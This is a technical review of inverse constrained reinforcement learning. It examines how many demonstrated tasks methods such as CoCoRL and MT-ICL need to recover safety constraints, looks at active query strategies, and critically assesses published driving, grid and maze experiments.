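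Lindner and colleagues mistake a density for a probability. They show that the density at every safe policy is at least exp(−βd/(1 − γ)), then use this figure as the probability that a demonstration lands exactly on a given corner. At β = 0, each of the four corners would have a probability of 1, for an impossible total of 4. A policy drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner. The hull therefore stays slightly smaller than the true safe set however many demonstrations there are, so some regret is certain on almost every task.

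The theorem's weaker claim, that the average regret falls to zero in the long run, is still true. Suppose that, in the version of the three-action example where the only feature is how often the agent chooses a, each expert picks this frequency at random between 0 and 0.5. After k experts, the highest frequency is on average 0.5/(k + 1) below the limit. On a task that rewards only a, the average regret is 0.05 after nine experts, even though all nine ignored their rewards.

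The original proof works if experts choose only among the corners. They then choose each corner with probability at least exp(−βR)/N, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest returns. At β = 0, the four corners of the example are equally likely, so the count is again nine tasks, as in the table.

### Recovering the constraint exactly

Without rewards, even demonstrations of every corner of the safe set don't show that the remaining policies are forbidden, so CoCoRL can't confirm that it has found the whole set. If the rewards are known, the safe set can be recovered exactly, and the number of tasks required depends on what other information about the rule is available. The table gives the smallest possible number of tasks for the three-action example.

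| What the learner knows about the rule | Fewest tasks | Rewards that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It limits how often the agent may choose a | 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| It is a single linear constraint | 2 | (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) |
| It consists of any number of linear constraints | 4 | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |

In the last row, the learner needs a demonstration of each corner, because a further constraint could exclude any corner that hasn't been demonstrated. It also needs an expert who wants only a. That expert stops at p_a = 0.5, which proves that every policy with p_a above 0.5 is forbidden. The expert is indifferent between b and c, so the count of four is based on the assumption that it chooses the corner (0.5, 0.5, 0).

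In Lemma 3.2, Kim and colleagues give a general count for a single linear constraint. Their cost function assigns a number to each of the |S||A| state-action pairs, and the limit on the total cost is zero. Since |S||A| independent points determine a flat boundary in |S||A| dimensions, they require that many experts. The experts must be optimal, none may be a mixture of the others, and all must lie strictly inside the set of achievable occupancy measures. By the lemma, the true cost function is then the only vector, apart from its scale, whose dot product with the difference between any two experts' occupancy measures is zero.

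This cannot be right, because all occupancy measures have the same total. Every policy takes one action per step, so the entries add up to the length of the run, or to 1/(1 − γ) with discounting. The entries of the difference between any two experts therefore add up to zero, so a cost function that assigns 1 to every entry also passes the test. In the three-action example, the difference between the first two experts is (0, 0.5, −0.5). Any cost function that assigns b and c the same cost gives zero, including the true one, (1, −1, −1), and (1, 1, 1), which doesn't single out any action to forbid.

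One repair is to use the occupancy measures themselves. Since both experts are exactly at the limit, their total costs must be zero, not just equal. For a cost function (c_a, c_b, c_c), this means

0.5c_a + 0.5c_b = 0

0.5c_a + 0.5c_c = 0

The solutions are the multiples of (1, −1, −1). The rewards settle the sign, because the experts wanted more of a.

With many states and discounting, some ambiguity remains. The flow conditions from the first section link visits across states, one condition per state, so some cost functions have the same total under every policy. Adding such a function to the true cost and adjusting the limit to match does not change which policies are safe, as long as the dynamics stay the same. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for rewards: a reward must be known up to a constant to carry over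 to new dynamics and constraints.

The flow conditions also reduce the number of experts needed. The achievable set has only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, so this number of independent experts at the limit is enough. This gives 2 experts instead of the lemma's 3 in the example, and 400 instead of 500 for a grid with 100 cells and five actions.

### Why the experts cannot all be inside

Requiring experts to lie strictly inside the achievable set causes a different problem. Such an expert can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction, so if it is at the cost limit, it can move along the limit without exceeding it. If the expert is optimal, no such move can earn more reward. Its reward must therefore be the same everywhere along the limit, which makes it equivalent to the cost, apart from scale.

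In the three-action example, the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is inside the triangle and at the limit. It is optimal for reward (1, 0, 0), but not for (1, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0, 0.5), whose experts are on the edge of the triangle. The lemma therefore excludes the two experts who together reveal the rule. It applies only to experts who want exactly what is forbidden or who are indifferent to everything. However many of these experts there are, they all have essentially the same task and differ only in how they break ties.

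The lemma's conditions cannot all hold at once in this example, because all three experts would have to be on the line p_a = 0.5, and the one in the middle would be a mixture of the other two. The argument actually requires the constraint to bind in every expert's task, and it allows experts on the edge of the achievable set.

Kim and colleagues do not rely on the lemma. They call its assumptions quite strong, because the learner would need optimal experts to demonstrate a large and diverse set of tasks.

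### Counts based on constraints instead of corners

A learner that knows the rewards can in principle avoid collecting the corners one by one. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) studies a person whose goal is known and fixed, but who faces an additional known restriction each day, such as a different price. The learner has to predict what the person will do without knowing their permanent constraints.

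Every observed choice lies on an edge of the hidden safe set, and the learner can identify an edge's line from three different choices on it. Jabbari and colleagues prove that if the daily restrictions are random, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to the number of edges. A ten-dimensional cube has 5,120 edges, so this bound is no better than one based on the number of corners.

They also give a learner that needs far more computing time but makes fewer mistakes. If the numbers have limited precision, the upper bound on its mistakes is proportional to the number of dimensions times the number of constraints. For the cube, that product is 10 × 20 = 200. The learner can learn the 20 inequalities without seeing all the corners they create. But a mistaken prediction may be an unsafe policy, so an agent that acted on its predictions could violate the constraints while learning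 them.

To learn hard constraints on states, the learner needs demonstrations that cover the safe region. Qadri and colleagues extend their result on inferred constraints to K tasks, provided that the combined demonstrations reach every safe state, but they do not say how large K must be. Suppose there are 100 safe cells and at least 5% of tasks pass through each one. The chance that K tasks all miss a particular cell is at most 0.95^K, so with 149 tasks it is at least 95% likely that every cell is visited. Demonstrations can never show that a cell is safe if no task passes through it.

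### Good behaviour on average

The average guarantee in Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 requires enough tasks for the learner's observed averages to be close to the true averages for every candidate constraint it considers.

For each candidate c, let V(c) be the difference between the learner's total cost and the expert's, averaged over all possible tasks. The learner estimates it from K tasks. According to Hoeffding's inequality, as their proof of Lemma 3.3 applies it, the estimate for a single candidate is wrong by at least ε with probability at most

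2 exp(−2Kε² / (2T)²)

where T is the number of steps. With |C| candidates, the chance that any of the estimates is that far off is at most |C| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for K gives

K ≥ (2T)² log(2|C|/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose there are a million candidates and 100 steps, and every estimate must be within 5 of the true value with 95% probability. The formula gives about 14,000 tasks. The number of candidates matters little, since a trillion would raise the count only to about 25,000. The required accuracy has a larger effect, because halving ε quadruples the count.

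The range in the formula is too small for the way Theorem 3.5 uses the lemma. Costs lie between −1 and 1, so the learner's total and the expert's each lie between −T and T. Their difference therefore lies between −2T and 2T, a range of 4T rather than the formula's 2T. Correcting the range multiplies the required number of tasks by four, to about 56,000. The theorem also uses the costs, under one candidate, of policies trained under another, so it needs accurate estimates for every pair of candidates. This raises the number of tasks to about 100,000.

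An inconsistency in the notation has the opposite effect. In the lemma, ε is an error in the total cost, but in the theorem it is an error per step. A total error of 5 over 100 steps is 0.05 per step. Putting 0.05 into the lemma's formula, as the theorem's wording suggests, would give 140 million tasks, which is 10,000 times too many.

None of these figures is realistic for human demonstrations, and the figures for neural networks are even higher. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent 2^320,000 different constraints, for which the original formula gives about 177 million tasks. With the ten tasks used in the maze test and a million candidates, the formula allows an error of 187, although the total cost can't exceed 100. The lemma therefore cannot explain why pooling a few tasks worked in that test. It has to allow for the most erratic differences between tasks and for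 candidates that no learner would ever choose.

### Fewer tasks for half of the guarantee

The reward half of Theorem 3.5 needs far fewer tasks because it depends only on how often the learned constraint forbids a new expert's policy.

Kim and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality here too, which gives about 3,500 tasks if the constraint may forbid at most 5% of experts. But MT-ICL keeps only candidates that permit *all* the experts it has seen. The probability that a candidate permits K random experts is below 0.95^K if it forbids more than 5% of experts overall. With a million candidates, 328 tasks are therefore enough to eliminate all of these with 95% probability. The average loss of reward compared with an expert is then at most 10 over 100 steps.

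The same saving does not apply to the safety half, because that half depends on how large the true costs are, not just on whether the experts meet a limit. More tasks also cannot remove the slack that the previous section added to the bound.

### Testing on further tasks

Many of the tasks required by Lemma 3.3 are needed because it has to cover every candidate in advance. After training, one can instead test the learned result on new tasks. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives such a test for a finished policy. Its guarantee concerns the share of new tasks on which the policy reaches a required level of performance, so good results on easy tasks cannot offset a few severe failures.

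The test first runs the policy repeatedly on each sampled task to find a level that its performance on that task very probably exceeds. It then combines these results into a lower limit on the share of all tasks that meet the requirement. In one example, an agent crosses a row of cells and may slip at each step, with a different chance of slipping in each task. Using 250 tasks and 1,000 runs of each, Schnitzer and colleagues obtained limits, at 99% confidence, that were close to the true shares.

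A simplified calculation shows why relatively few tasks are enough. If the learner fails on more than 5% of tasks, it passes 59 random ones in a row with probability below 5%. So 59 passes show with 95% confidence that it is safe on at least 95% of tasks. If the learner fails one test, the same conclusion requires 93 tasks in total. These counts do not depend on the number of states or on how many candidate constraints the learner considered. They hold only if the tester can tell for certain whether the learner is safe on each task, which takes many runs per task when the limit is soft.

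The test tasks must also be separate from the demonstrations, and someone has to judge the learner's behaviour, because the true cost is hidden from the learner. That may still be practical, since a person who could not write down a complete rule for handling plates can see whether the robot has broken a plate. But the robot may break some plates during the test, so if breaking a rule is dangerous, the testing would have to take place in a simulator.

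*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) analyses how a learner should explore its environment to infer constraints efficiently. It bounds the amount of data the learner collects while exploring, not the number of tasks that experts must demonstrate.

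## Can fewer tasks suffice if the learner chooses them?

A learner given random tasks sees the common corners of the true safe set repeatedly before it sees the rare ones. In the ten-dimensional cube from the previous section, with all 1,024 corners equally likely, it would need about 7,700 tasks on average to see every corner. If the learner can choose the expert's tasks, slightly more than 1,000 are enough, and it also learns that no corner is missing.

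### Asking for a corner

Suppose the learner may set the expert's reward to any weighted sum of the features, w · f(s, a). The return of a policy π is then w · f(π), so an optimal expert demonstrates the safe policy whose f(π) lies furthest in the direction w. *Geometric Probing* (Skiena, 1988) compares this kind of measurement to moving a flat palm towards an object until it touches. Here the learner chooses the palm's direction, and the expert's demonstration gives the point of contact.

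The facets of CoCoRL's hull suggest which directions to try. Each facet is an inequality a_m · x ≤ b_m, which may be a true limit or a spurious one. The learner sets the reward to a_m · f(s, a) and looks at the expert's return:

- If the return is b_m, no safe policy lies beyond the facet, so the learner marks it as confirmed.
- If the return is higher, the expert has shown a safe policy outside the hull. The learner adds it, recomputes the facets and continues.

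In the three-action example, the hull of the three demonstrations has three sides. Every policy satisfies p_c ≥ 0, so that side needs no query. The other two need one each:

| Side of the hull | Reward for (a, b, c) | Highest return in the hull | Expert's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_c ≤ p_a | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | Always c, return 1 | New corner |
| p_a ≤ 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | a half the time, return 0.5 | Confirmed |

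The query that rewards c adds the missing corner to the hull and removes the spurious rule. The enlarged hull has two new sides, p_a ≥ 0 and p_b ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies. The query that rewards a confirms the hidden rule. Two queries therefore settle the three quarters of the triangle that the unlabelled demonstrations left undecided.

### Counting the queries

Each query either finds a new corner of the true safe set or confirms a new facet. Once the learner has a starting hull, it therefore needs at most one query for each corner and each facet. For the cube, that is 1,024 + 20 = 1,044 queries.

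*Probing convex polytopes* (Dobkin, Edelsbrunner and Yap, 1990) studies how many probes of various kinds it takes to determine a convex polytope in any number of dimensions. For probes that return both the best value and a corner that achieves it, Skiena concludes that the number of probes necessary and sufficient is the number of corners plus the number of facets (Theorem 3.7).

The argument for necessity relies on the false assumption that each probe can verify only one corner or one facet. A probe aimed perpendicular to a side of a triangle verifies that side and also returns one of its corners, so three probes, rather than six, could verify the whole triangle. The count is still right in the worst case, because a learner that doesn't know the shape can't aim perpendicular to a facet, except by luck, until it has found enough corners to determine the facet's direction.

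The learner also needs fewer probes because it sees the expert's behaviour. A polygon with n corners takes 2n probes, but it would take 3n + 1 if the learner saw only the expert's return, according to a result that Skiena credits to Li.

These counts assume that the expert always answers with a corner. An expert who has to maximise a might play (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is in the middle of a side. Csirmaz (2018), in *Inner approximation algorithm for solving linear multiobjective optimization problems*, proves that the procedure still finishes, but the limit on the number of queries rises from v + f to 2^v + f, where v is the number of corners and f the number of facets (Theorems 7 and 8). The proof implies a much lower limit for the cube, because each answer that enlarges the hull lies inside a different corner, edge or higher-dimensional face, and the cube has about 59,000 of these. The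 learner can avoid the problem by giving the expert enough further goals for breaking ties that the answer is always a corner.

The computation may be harder than the queries. Csirmaz warns that the intermediate hulls can have many more facets than the final one, and that this can become a serious problem in about six or more dimensions.

### Experts who answer imperfectly

If an expert earns slightly less reward than the best safe policy would, the learner may confirm a facet that isn't a true limit. The learner may then get less reward on a new task, but it stays safe because the hull still contains only mixtures of safe demonstrations.

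Bhattacharyya, Kannan and Kumar (2023), in *Random Separating Hyperplane Theorem and Learning Polytopes*, prove that approximate answers can be enough. Their learner asks for the best point in many random directions and takes the convex hull of the answers, without computing any facets. For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries is polynomial in the numbers of corners and features, but the degree rises as the accuracy gets finer. The error the learner can tolerate in each answer shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of features. The answers may also lie slightly outside the true set, so the hull can include unsafe policies.

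### Which queries are worth asking

If the new task's reward is a weighted sum of the features, the learner can ask the expert to demonstrate that task, and this one query gives the best safe policy. Mapping the whole safe set makes sense if the expert won't be available later, if there will be many new tasks, or if the new reward depends on something the features leave out, as it does for driving straight across the junction.

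But in the driving example, some queries would be unacceptable. To find the upper limit on collisions, the learner would have to reward a driver for crashing as often as the rules permit.

Queries in the opposite direction are harmless and still useful. For example, if every recorded driver sometimes speeds, one demonstration from a driver asked not to speed at all would remove the hull's spurious lower limit on speeding.

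Tasks can also differ in the robot's start and goal, which are more natural to choose than a reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the learner choose both when learning hard constraints on states. The learner knows the demonstrator's cost function, which favours short, smooth paths. As in Chou and colleagues' 2020 method, it uses the KKT conditions to find where a demonstration touches the hidden constraint. It then fits a Gaussian process to these points. This statistical model gives a best guess and an uncertainty for the constraint function at every state.

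The learner then draws several plausible constraints from the model. It finds the point on each constraint's boundary where the model is most uncertain, and picks a start and a goal so that the expert's path should touch the boundary there. If the forbidden region bulges outwards at that point, for example, the straight line from start to goal should cut slightly into it, so that the expert has to go around. Qiu and colleagues found that choosing starts and goals this way recovered constraints more accurately than choosing them at random, in simulation and with a real robot arm.

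### Learning a shared reward by choosing tasks

The counts are much smaller if the tasks share an unknown reward instead of a constraint. Amin and colleagues study a person who maximises R + θ, where R is the task's known reward and θ is an unknown reward that is the same in every task, with a value between −1 and 1 for each state.

If the learner may choose both the rewards and the environments, it can find θ by binary search, with each demonstration halving the range of possible values. One state is a reference state with zero reward, and from every other state the person can either stay or move there. The person stays in state s if R(s) + θ(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose θ(s) is 0.3. With R(s) = 0 the person stays, so θ(s) is at least 0. With R(s) = −0.5 the person leaves, so θ(s) is at most 0.5.

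A demonstration shows what the person would do in every state, so the learner can run all the searches at once. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every value to within 0.01, however many states there are. A slightly more complicated argument works even if the learner can change only the environment, as in the earlier paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

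In the other main setting, an adversary chooses the tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every value of θ that is still possible, and acts as if θ were at its centre. When the learner makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy is better than the proposal under the true θ but not under the central one. The learner therefore discards half of the ellipsoid and fits a smaller one around the rest.

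Each mistake shrinks the volume by a fixed factor, and the volume can't fall below that of a small ball around the true values. The proof therefore gives at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes for d unknown values, or about 1,065 for ten values and ε = 0.1. An adversary can present any number of tasks, but repeating familiar ones causes no further mistakes.

| Who chooses what | What the bound counts | Bound |
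|---|---|---|
| The learner chooses rewards and environments | Demonstrations | O(log(1/ε)) |
| The learner chooses rewards in a fixed environment | Demonstrations | O(d² log(d/ε)) |
| An adversary chooses rewards and environments | Mistakes | O(d² log(d/ε)), and at least of order d log(1/ε) in the worst case |

The fixed environment is the closest match to learning a shared constraint. In that setting, accuracy also depends on how much the available policies differ. For example, if every policy spends as much time in one state as in another, the learner cannot determine how θ is divided between those two states, whatever rewards it chooses.

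### Why a shared constraint is harder

The binary search works because θ has the same weight in every task, so the learner can vary the known reward until the expert's choice changes. A limit has no such weight to find because, as the second section explained, an expert who obeys a limit stops at the same point no matter how much more reward is available beyond it.

In the three-action example, that stopping point reveals the limit directly. In general, though, θ is a single point, and every mistake narrows down where it can be. A safe set can have any number of constraints, and each affects the expert only in tasks where it binds.

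Knowing the form of the constraints can make up for this. If the learner knew that the ten-dimensional cube had a separate lower and upper limit for each feature, it would need only two queries, one rewarding all ten features and one penalising them all.

### Choosing the environment

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics instead of the reward. A single expert, whose unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, gives demonstrations in environments that the learner picks from a list. The expert acts with a known amount of randomness. The aim is to find a reward that leads to good policies in every environment on the list.

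The method first goes through the environments in turn as a warm-up. For each environment, the learner then estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to small changes in each part of the reward. A strong response means that demonstrations there are informative about that part. The learner repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts for which it has collected the least.

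After n rounds with m recordings each, the return lost in the worst environment is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

d* d_U / (nm)

Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments can reveal, and d* also accounts for how noisy the recordings are (Theorem 3.6). The number of environments doesn't appear in this bound, but it affects the length of the warm-up, which must take up at most half of the rounds. If a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal, some error remains there however many recordings the learner collects (Theorem 3.7).

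In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 recordings as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The theorem doesn't cover this version. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal, because an expert who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the reachable cells are equally rewarding.

Villin and colleagues' method would need a different measure of information to learn constraints this way. Their expert's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, whereas a constrained expert's behaviour doesn't change when a limit that isn't binding shifts slightly. The learner could instead choose the environment whose demonstration should rule out the most candidate constraints. The method would also need a separate multiplier for each environment, because the gain from breaking a rule depends on the dynamics. Its estimates would have to be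 conservative, since a small error in a limit can make a policy unsafe, while a small error in a reward only slightly reduces the return.

Varying the dynamics could also provide information that new rewards can't. Qadri and colleagues showed that demonstrations with one car can't distinguish a rule against hitting trees from a rule against entering any state in which a crash is inevitable. Better brakes would make the crash avoidable in some of those states, so a driver who had them would enter some states that the first driver avoided.

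### What the learner gives up

A learner that chooses the tasks knows their rewards, but it gives up the main practical advantage of Lindner and colleagues' CoCoRL, which can learn from recordings of people pursuing their own goals without asking what those goals were. Chosen tasks require an expert who is available, understands the assigned reward and pursues nothing else. A driver told to go as fast as the rules allow may still slow down for comfort, and the learner would then mistake that preference for a safety constraint.

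The learner can keep most of the advantage by using unlabelled recordings first. It builds the hull, solves the new task inside it and checks which facets prevent a higher return. It needs to query the expert only about those facets. On the task that rewards only c, for instance, the facet to query is p_c ≤ p_a, and the expert's answer raises the learner's return from 0.5 to 1.

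## What have experiments on new tasks shown?

The clearest test of transfer is a driving simulation in which CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction, then drove straight across it safely. MT-ICL's main test is a maze with ten goals, but Kim and colleagues evaluated the learner on the same ten goals used in the demonstrations, so this test did not measure transfer to new goals. Both sets of experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their experts were simulated agents trained to obey the true constraint.

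### CoCoRL on small grids

Lindner and colleagues first used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells. The agent earns reward in the goal cells, and four constraints restrict how often it may visit the limited ones. At each step it moves in one of four directions or stays put, but with a fixed probability it takes a random action instead. They repeated each test with 100 random seeds, under three conditions:

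- **Same tasks:** the new reward comes from the same distribution as the experts' rewards.
- **New tasks:** the goal cells are in new random places.
- **Changed environment:** the experts take a random action 20% of the time, and the learner never does.

The experiments compared CoCoRL with the three IRL baselines from the second section and with an idealised form of imitation. The imitator has exact copies of the experts' policies and uses whichever one gets the most reward on the new task.

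CoCoRL was safe in all three conditions. In the first two, the imitator's results were identical to CoCoRL's, as expected when the features are full occupancy measures. In the changed environment, the imitator broke the constraints.

The IRL baselines came closest to safety on the same tasks but still had many violations. Their results look slightly better in an appendix that plots the 95th percentile of the cost, which leaves out only the worst 5% of runs. By that measure, two of the baselines became safe once they had enough demonstrations, though they got less reward than the best safe policy. The third, which was given the experts' true rewards, got a lot of reward but stayed unsafe.

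CoCoRL's perfect safety record on the grids is weak evidence, because every assumption of its safety proof holds there. The learner knows the experts' feature expectations exactly and solves the new problem exactly by linear programming, so only a bug in the code could have produced an unsafe policy.

Lindner and colleagues report that CoCoRL approaches the best safe return as demonstrations accumulate. Their convergence proof does not guarantee this for new goals, however, because it assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Experiments on new goals could therefore have found either high or low returns. For example, a mixture of the experts will never stop at a new goal cell if none of them ever stopped there.

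The "same tasks" condition was also fairly easy. According to the appendix, every goal cell is worth about 1 to every expert, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9, so arriving one step later reduces a goal's value by about 10%. Most experts should therefore head for one of the nearest goals that the constraints allow, and their demonstrations should overlap a lot. The main text instead describes the rewards as uniform between 0 and 1. The appendix also calls the grid deterministic but gives a 0.2 chance of a random action in this condition.

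Copying a policy into a changed environment is risky because the policy may have relied on the old environment to stay within the limit. Suppose an expert keeps trying to stay in a limited cell away from the edge. On the noisy grid, random actions push it out on about one step in six, which helps keep it under the limit. On the deterministic grid, the same policy never leaves the cell, so it can exceed the limit.

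But the change was in the easier direction, because an agent on the deterministic grid can always reproduce the experts' visits by randomizing its actions. An agent moving from a deterministic grid to a noisy one could not cancel out the noise.

### CoCoRL at a junction

The driving test takes place at a four-way junction with other traffic in highway-env, a two-dimensional simulator. Each simulated driver has a goal of turning left, turning right or going straight, and its own preferences about speed and heading. The three conditions follow the same pattern as before. For the new task, all the demonstrations show left or right turns, and the learner has to go straight. For the changed environment, the other drivers are cautious in the demonstrations but aggressive in the test, where they keep smaller gaps.

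| Condition | CoCoRL | IRL | Idealised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | Safe | Decent return, often unsafe | Safe, with a higher return than CoCoRL |
| Going straight | Safe, with a good return | More violations than on the same tasks | Much lower return than CoCoRL |
| Aggressive traffic | Safe | Often unsafe | Unsafe |

The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which also reduce the reward. They broke the rules that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit and the minimum distance to other cars.

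Going straight is the only new task in these experiments on which CoCoRL did better than the imitator. The result comes from one junction and five random seeds, and it depends on two choices that made the task easier.

First, the learner didn't have to work out how to go straight. All the cars use the same type of controller, which picks the route with the highest reward and then sets the acceleration with a formula containing five adjustable numbers. The learner only had to tune those five numbers, so the new task required the same kind of driving on a different route.

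Second, Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four of their nine features, leaving out the ones that record which way a car went. Including those would have made the test impossible. Every demonstrator has a total of zero for "reached the goal by going straight", so every policy in the hull would also have a total of zero and could not do the new task. Adding demonstrations by drivers who went straight would fix this, but then going straight would no longer be a new task.

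The four remaining features are exactly the four quantities that the true constraints limit. A much simpler learner could therefore record the highest total for each feature among the demonstrators and stay at or below all four. This is safe, because each true constraint is an upper limit on one feature, and it allows everything in the hull and more. This learner would have to assume that the constraints have this form, which CoCoRL doesn't. Lindner and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much of CoCoRL's success comes from the hull and how much from the choice of features.

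### Two hundred demonstrations and a parked car

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns at the junction. With fewer, it sometimes found no policy inside the hull and fell back on the default controller, which waits before the junction. Lindner and colleagues count these runs as safe, so CoCoRL's safety record with few demonstrations comes partly from runs in which the car just waited. They also checked the other runs, and every policy found inside the hull was in fact safe.

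Besides the small hull, the search itself may cause some of the fallbacks. It ranks randomly sampled controllers by how many constraints they break, then by how badly, then by reward. If very few controllers meet all the constraints, it may never sample one. When the traffic is the same as in the demonstrations, a solution always exists, so a better search might manage with fewer than 200. The imitator's higher return on the same tasks also suggests that the search is part of the problem, since the imitator has access to the experts' policies and doesn't have to search.

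### MT-ICL's single-task tests

Kim and colleagues began with a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, which earned reward for moving forwards. In one test it had to keep its speed at or below 0.75, and in the other it had to stay on one side of a diagonal line. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and each test used 20 recorded runs.

In both tests, the learned constraint converged to the true one. The learner earned at least as much reward as the expert, and its violations approached the expert's. However, the constraint class contained only linear functions of speed in the first test and of position in the second, so the learner was given the relevant quantity and had to find only a threshold or a line.

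They then made the experts worse by adding random noise to every action. The method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the learner was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward. This agrees with Theorem 3.1, which doesn't require an optimal expert. They did not try the slightly wrong constraint on another task, where the error could matter more.

### The comparison with Chou and colleagues

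An appendix compares the single-task version of the method with a method that Kim and colleagues adapted from Chou and colleagues' 2018 work. The original samples whole trajectories, which Kim and colleagues considered infeasible for the ant, whose state has 30 dimensions and whose runs last more than 1,000 steps.

They replaced two parts of the original method. To find better trajectories, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from an imitation of the expert, and kept the runs that earned more reward than the expert. They also replaced the integer program with the regression from their own method. The adapted method still estimates the constraint only once, whereas theirs repeats the process. The results are averages over three seeds.

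| Constraint | Method | Error in the constraint | Reward compared with the expert | True cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Adapted from Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
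| Speed | Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Adapted from Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

By round 10, Kim and colleagues' method is better on every measure. In the speed test, all of this advantage comes from repeating the rounds, since after one round its constraint is no more accurate than the adapted method's and its policy is less safe. In the position test, its constraint is more accurate after the first round.

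This comparison is weak evidence about the original method. Chou and colleagues' main contribution was a way to certify which states are safe or unsafe, and the adapted version does not certify any. They also designed their method to combine demonstrations of several tasks, but the comparison uses only one task at a time.

### The maze with ten goals

The multi-task test puts the ant in a maze whose walls it can walk through, but each step inside a wall has a cost of 1. The maze has ten goals, all in the rightmost column, and two starting points on the left. The learner is given the reward for each goal but not the locations of the walls.

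After one round, the learner matched the experts' reward and constraint violations on all ten tasks. Over further rounds, it recovered approximately the whole maze. A constraint learned from a single goal included walls that weren't in the maze and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed, for the reasons given in the fourth section.

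These comparisons are good evidence that pooling gives a more accurate constraint than the alternatives. They don't directly test a new task, because Kim and colleagues held back none of the ten goals. Instead, the researchers infer from the recovered walls that the constraint would generalise. This inference is reasonable for goals that an agent can reach through corridors the experts used, since an accurate map of those corridors works for any such goal. It is weaker for goals in parts of the maze that no expert visited, because the learner might mark those parts as walls.

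The learner's success on the ten tasks is not strong evidence that its constraint is accurate either. The learner matched the experts after one round, before it had recovered the walls, so a learner can do well on the demonstrated tasks with a constraint that is still quite inaccurate.

The control problem was also simpler than one might expect for a robot. A planner chose a route on a 10 × 10 grid, and ready-made controllers walked the ant in one of four directions. The planning problem was therefore a grid world like those in the CoCoRL tests, though the learner learned the constraint from the ant's continuous position.

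### Later tests of MT-ICL

Qadri and colleagues ran MT-ICL again in 2025 with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They used about 200 combinations of start and goal, compared with ten in the maze, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. Gokul Swamy is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

Qadri and colleagues tested a car that could turn sharply and change speed quickly, and a less agile one. For each car, they used a fine grid to calculate the states from which a collision was inevitable, then compared these with the states that MT-ICL marked as unsafe. The two sets looked similar for both cars, and the unsafe region was larger for the less agile one. The experiment supports the claim that MT-ICL can recover a shared constraint from many tasks. But it measured how well the constraint classified states, not whether a policy trained with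 it was safe on a new start and goal.

In simulation, Yang and Sibai also used a variant of MT-ICL for their safety filters. The real-robot results in earlier sections, such as those from Liu and Zhu's drone and Qiu and colleagues' robot arm, come from other methods.

### Recent work on related methods

Kim and colleagues did not run CoCoRL, Lindner and colleagues did not run MT-ICL, and Zhang and colleagues ran neither. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with ICSDICE and two imitation methods.

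Zhang and colleagues also compared imitation with learned constraints in four mazes, testing each method from 20 starting points per maze. IQ-Learn, which only imitates, reached the goal from an average of 5 to 14 starting points, depending on the maze. A planner using the constraint learned by ICSDICE reached it from 17 to 19, but broke the true constraint more often than IQ-Learn did. The planner also had its own controller, so the constraint alone doesn't explain the difference.

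Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each learned map matched the true obstacles. They divided the area where the map and the obstacles overlap by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.71 over the four mazes, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE.

All of these experiments used synthetic demonstrations. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) used human demonstrations. For each of four simulated tasks, they recorded 40 runs, all without violations, in which a person controlled the robot from a keyboard. They trained each learner with a known reward and tested it on the same task. Their method, SafeQIL, lowers the estimated value of states unlike those in the recordings, without learning an explicit constraint. VICRL, an earlier method, infers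 a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | Person: cost / reward | No constraint: cost / reward | VICRL: cost / reward | SafeQIL: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 |
| Press buttons with a car | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 |
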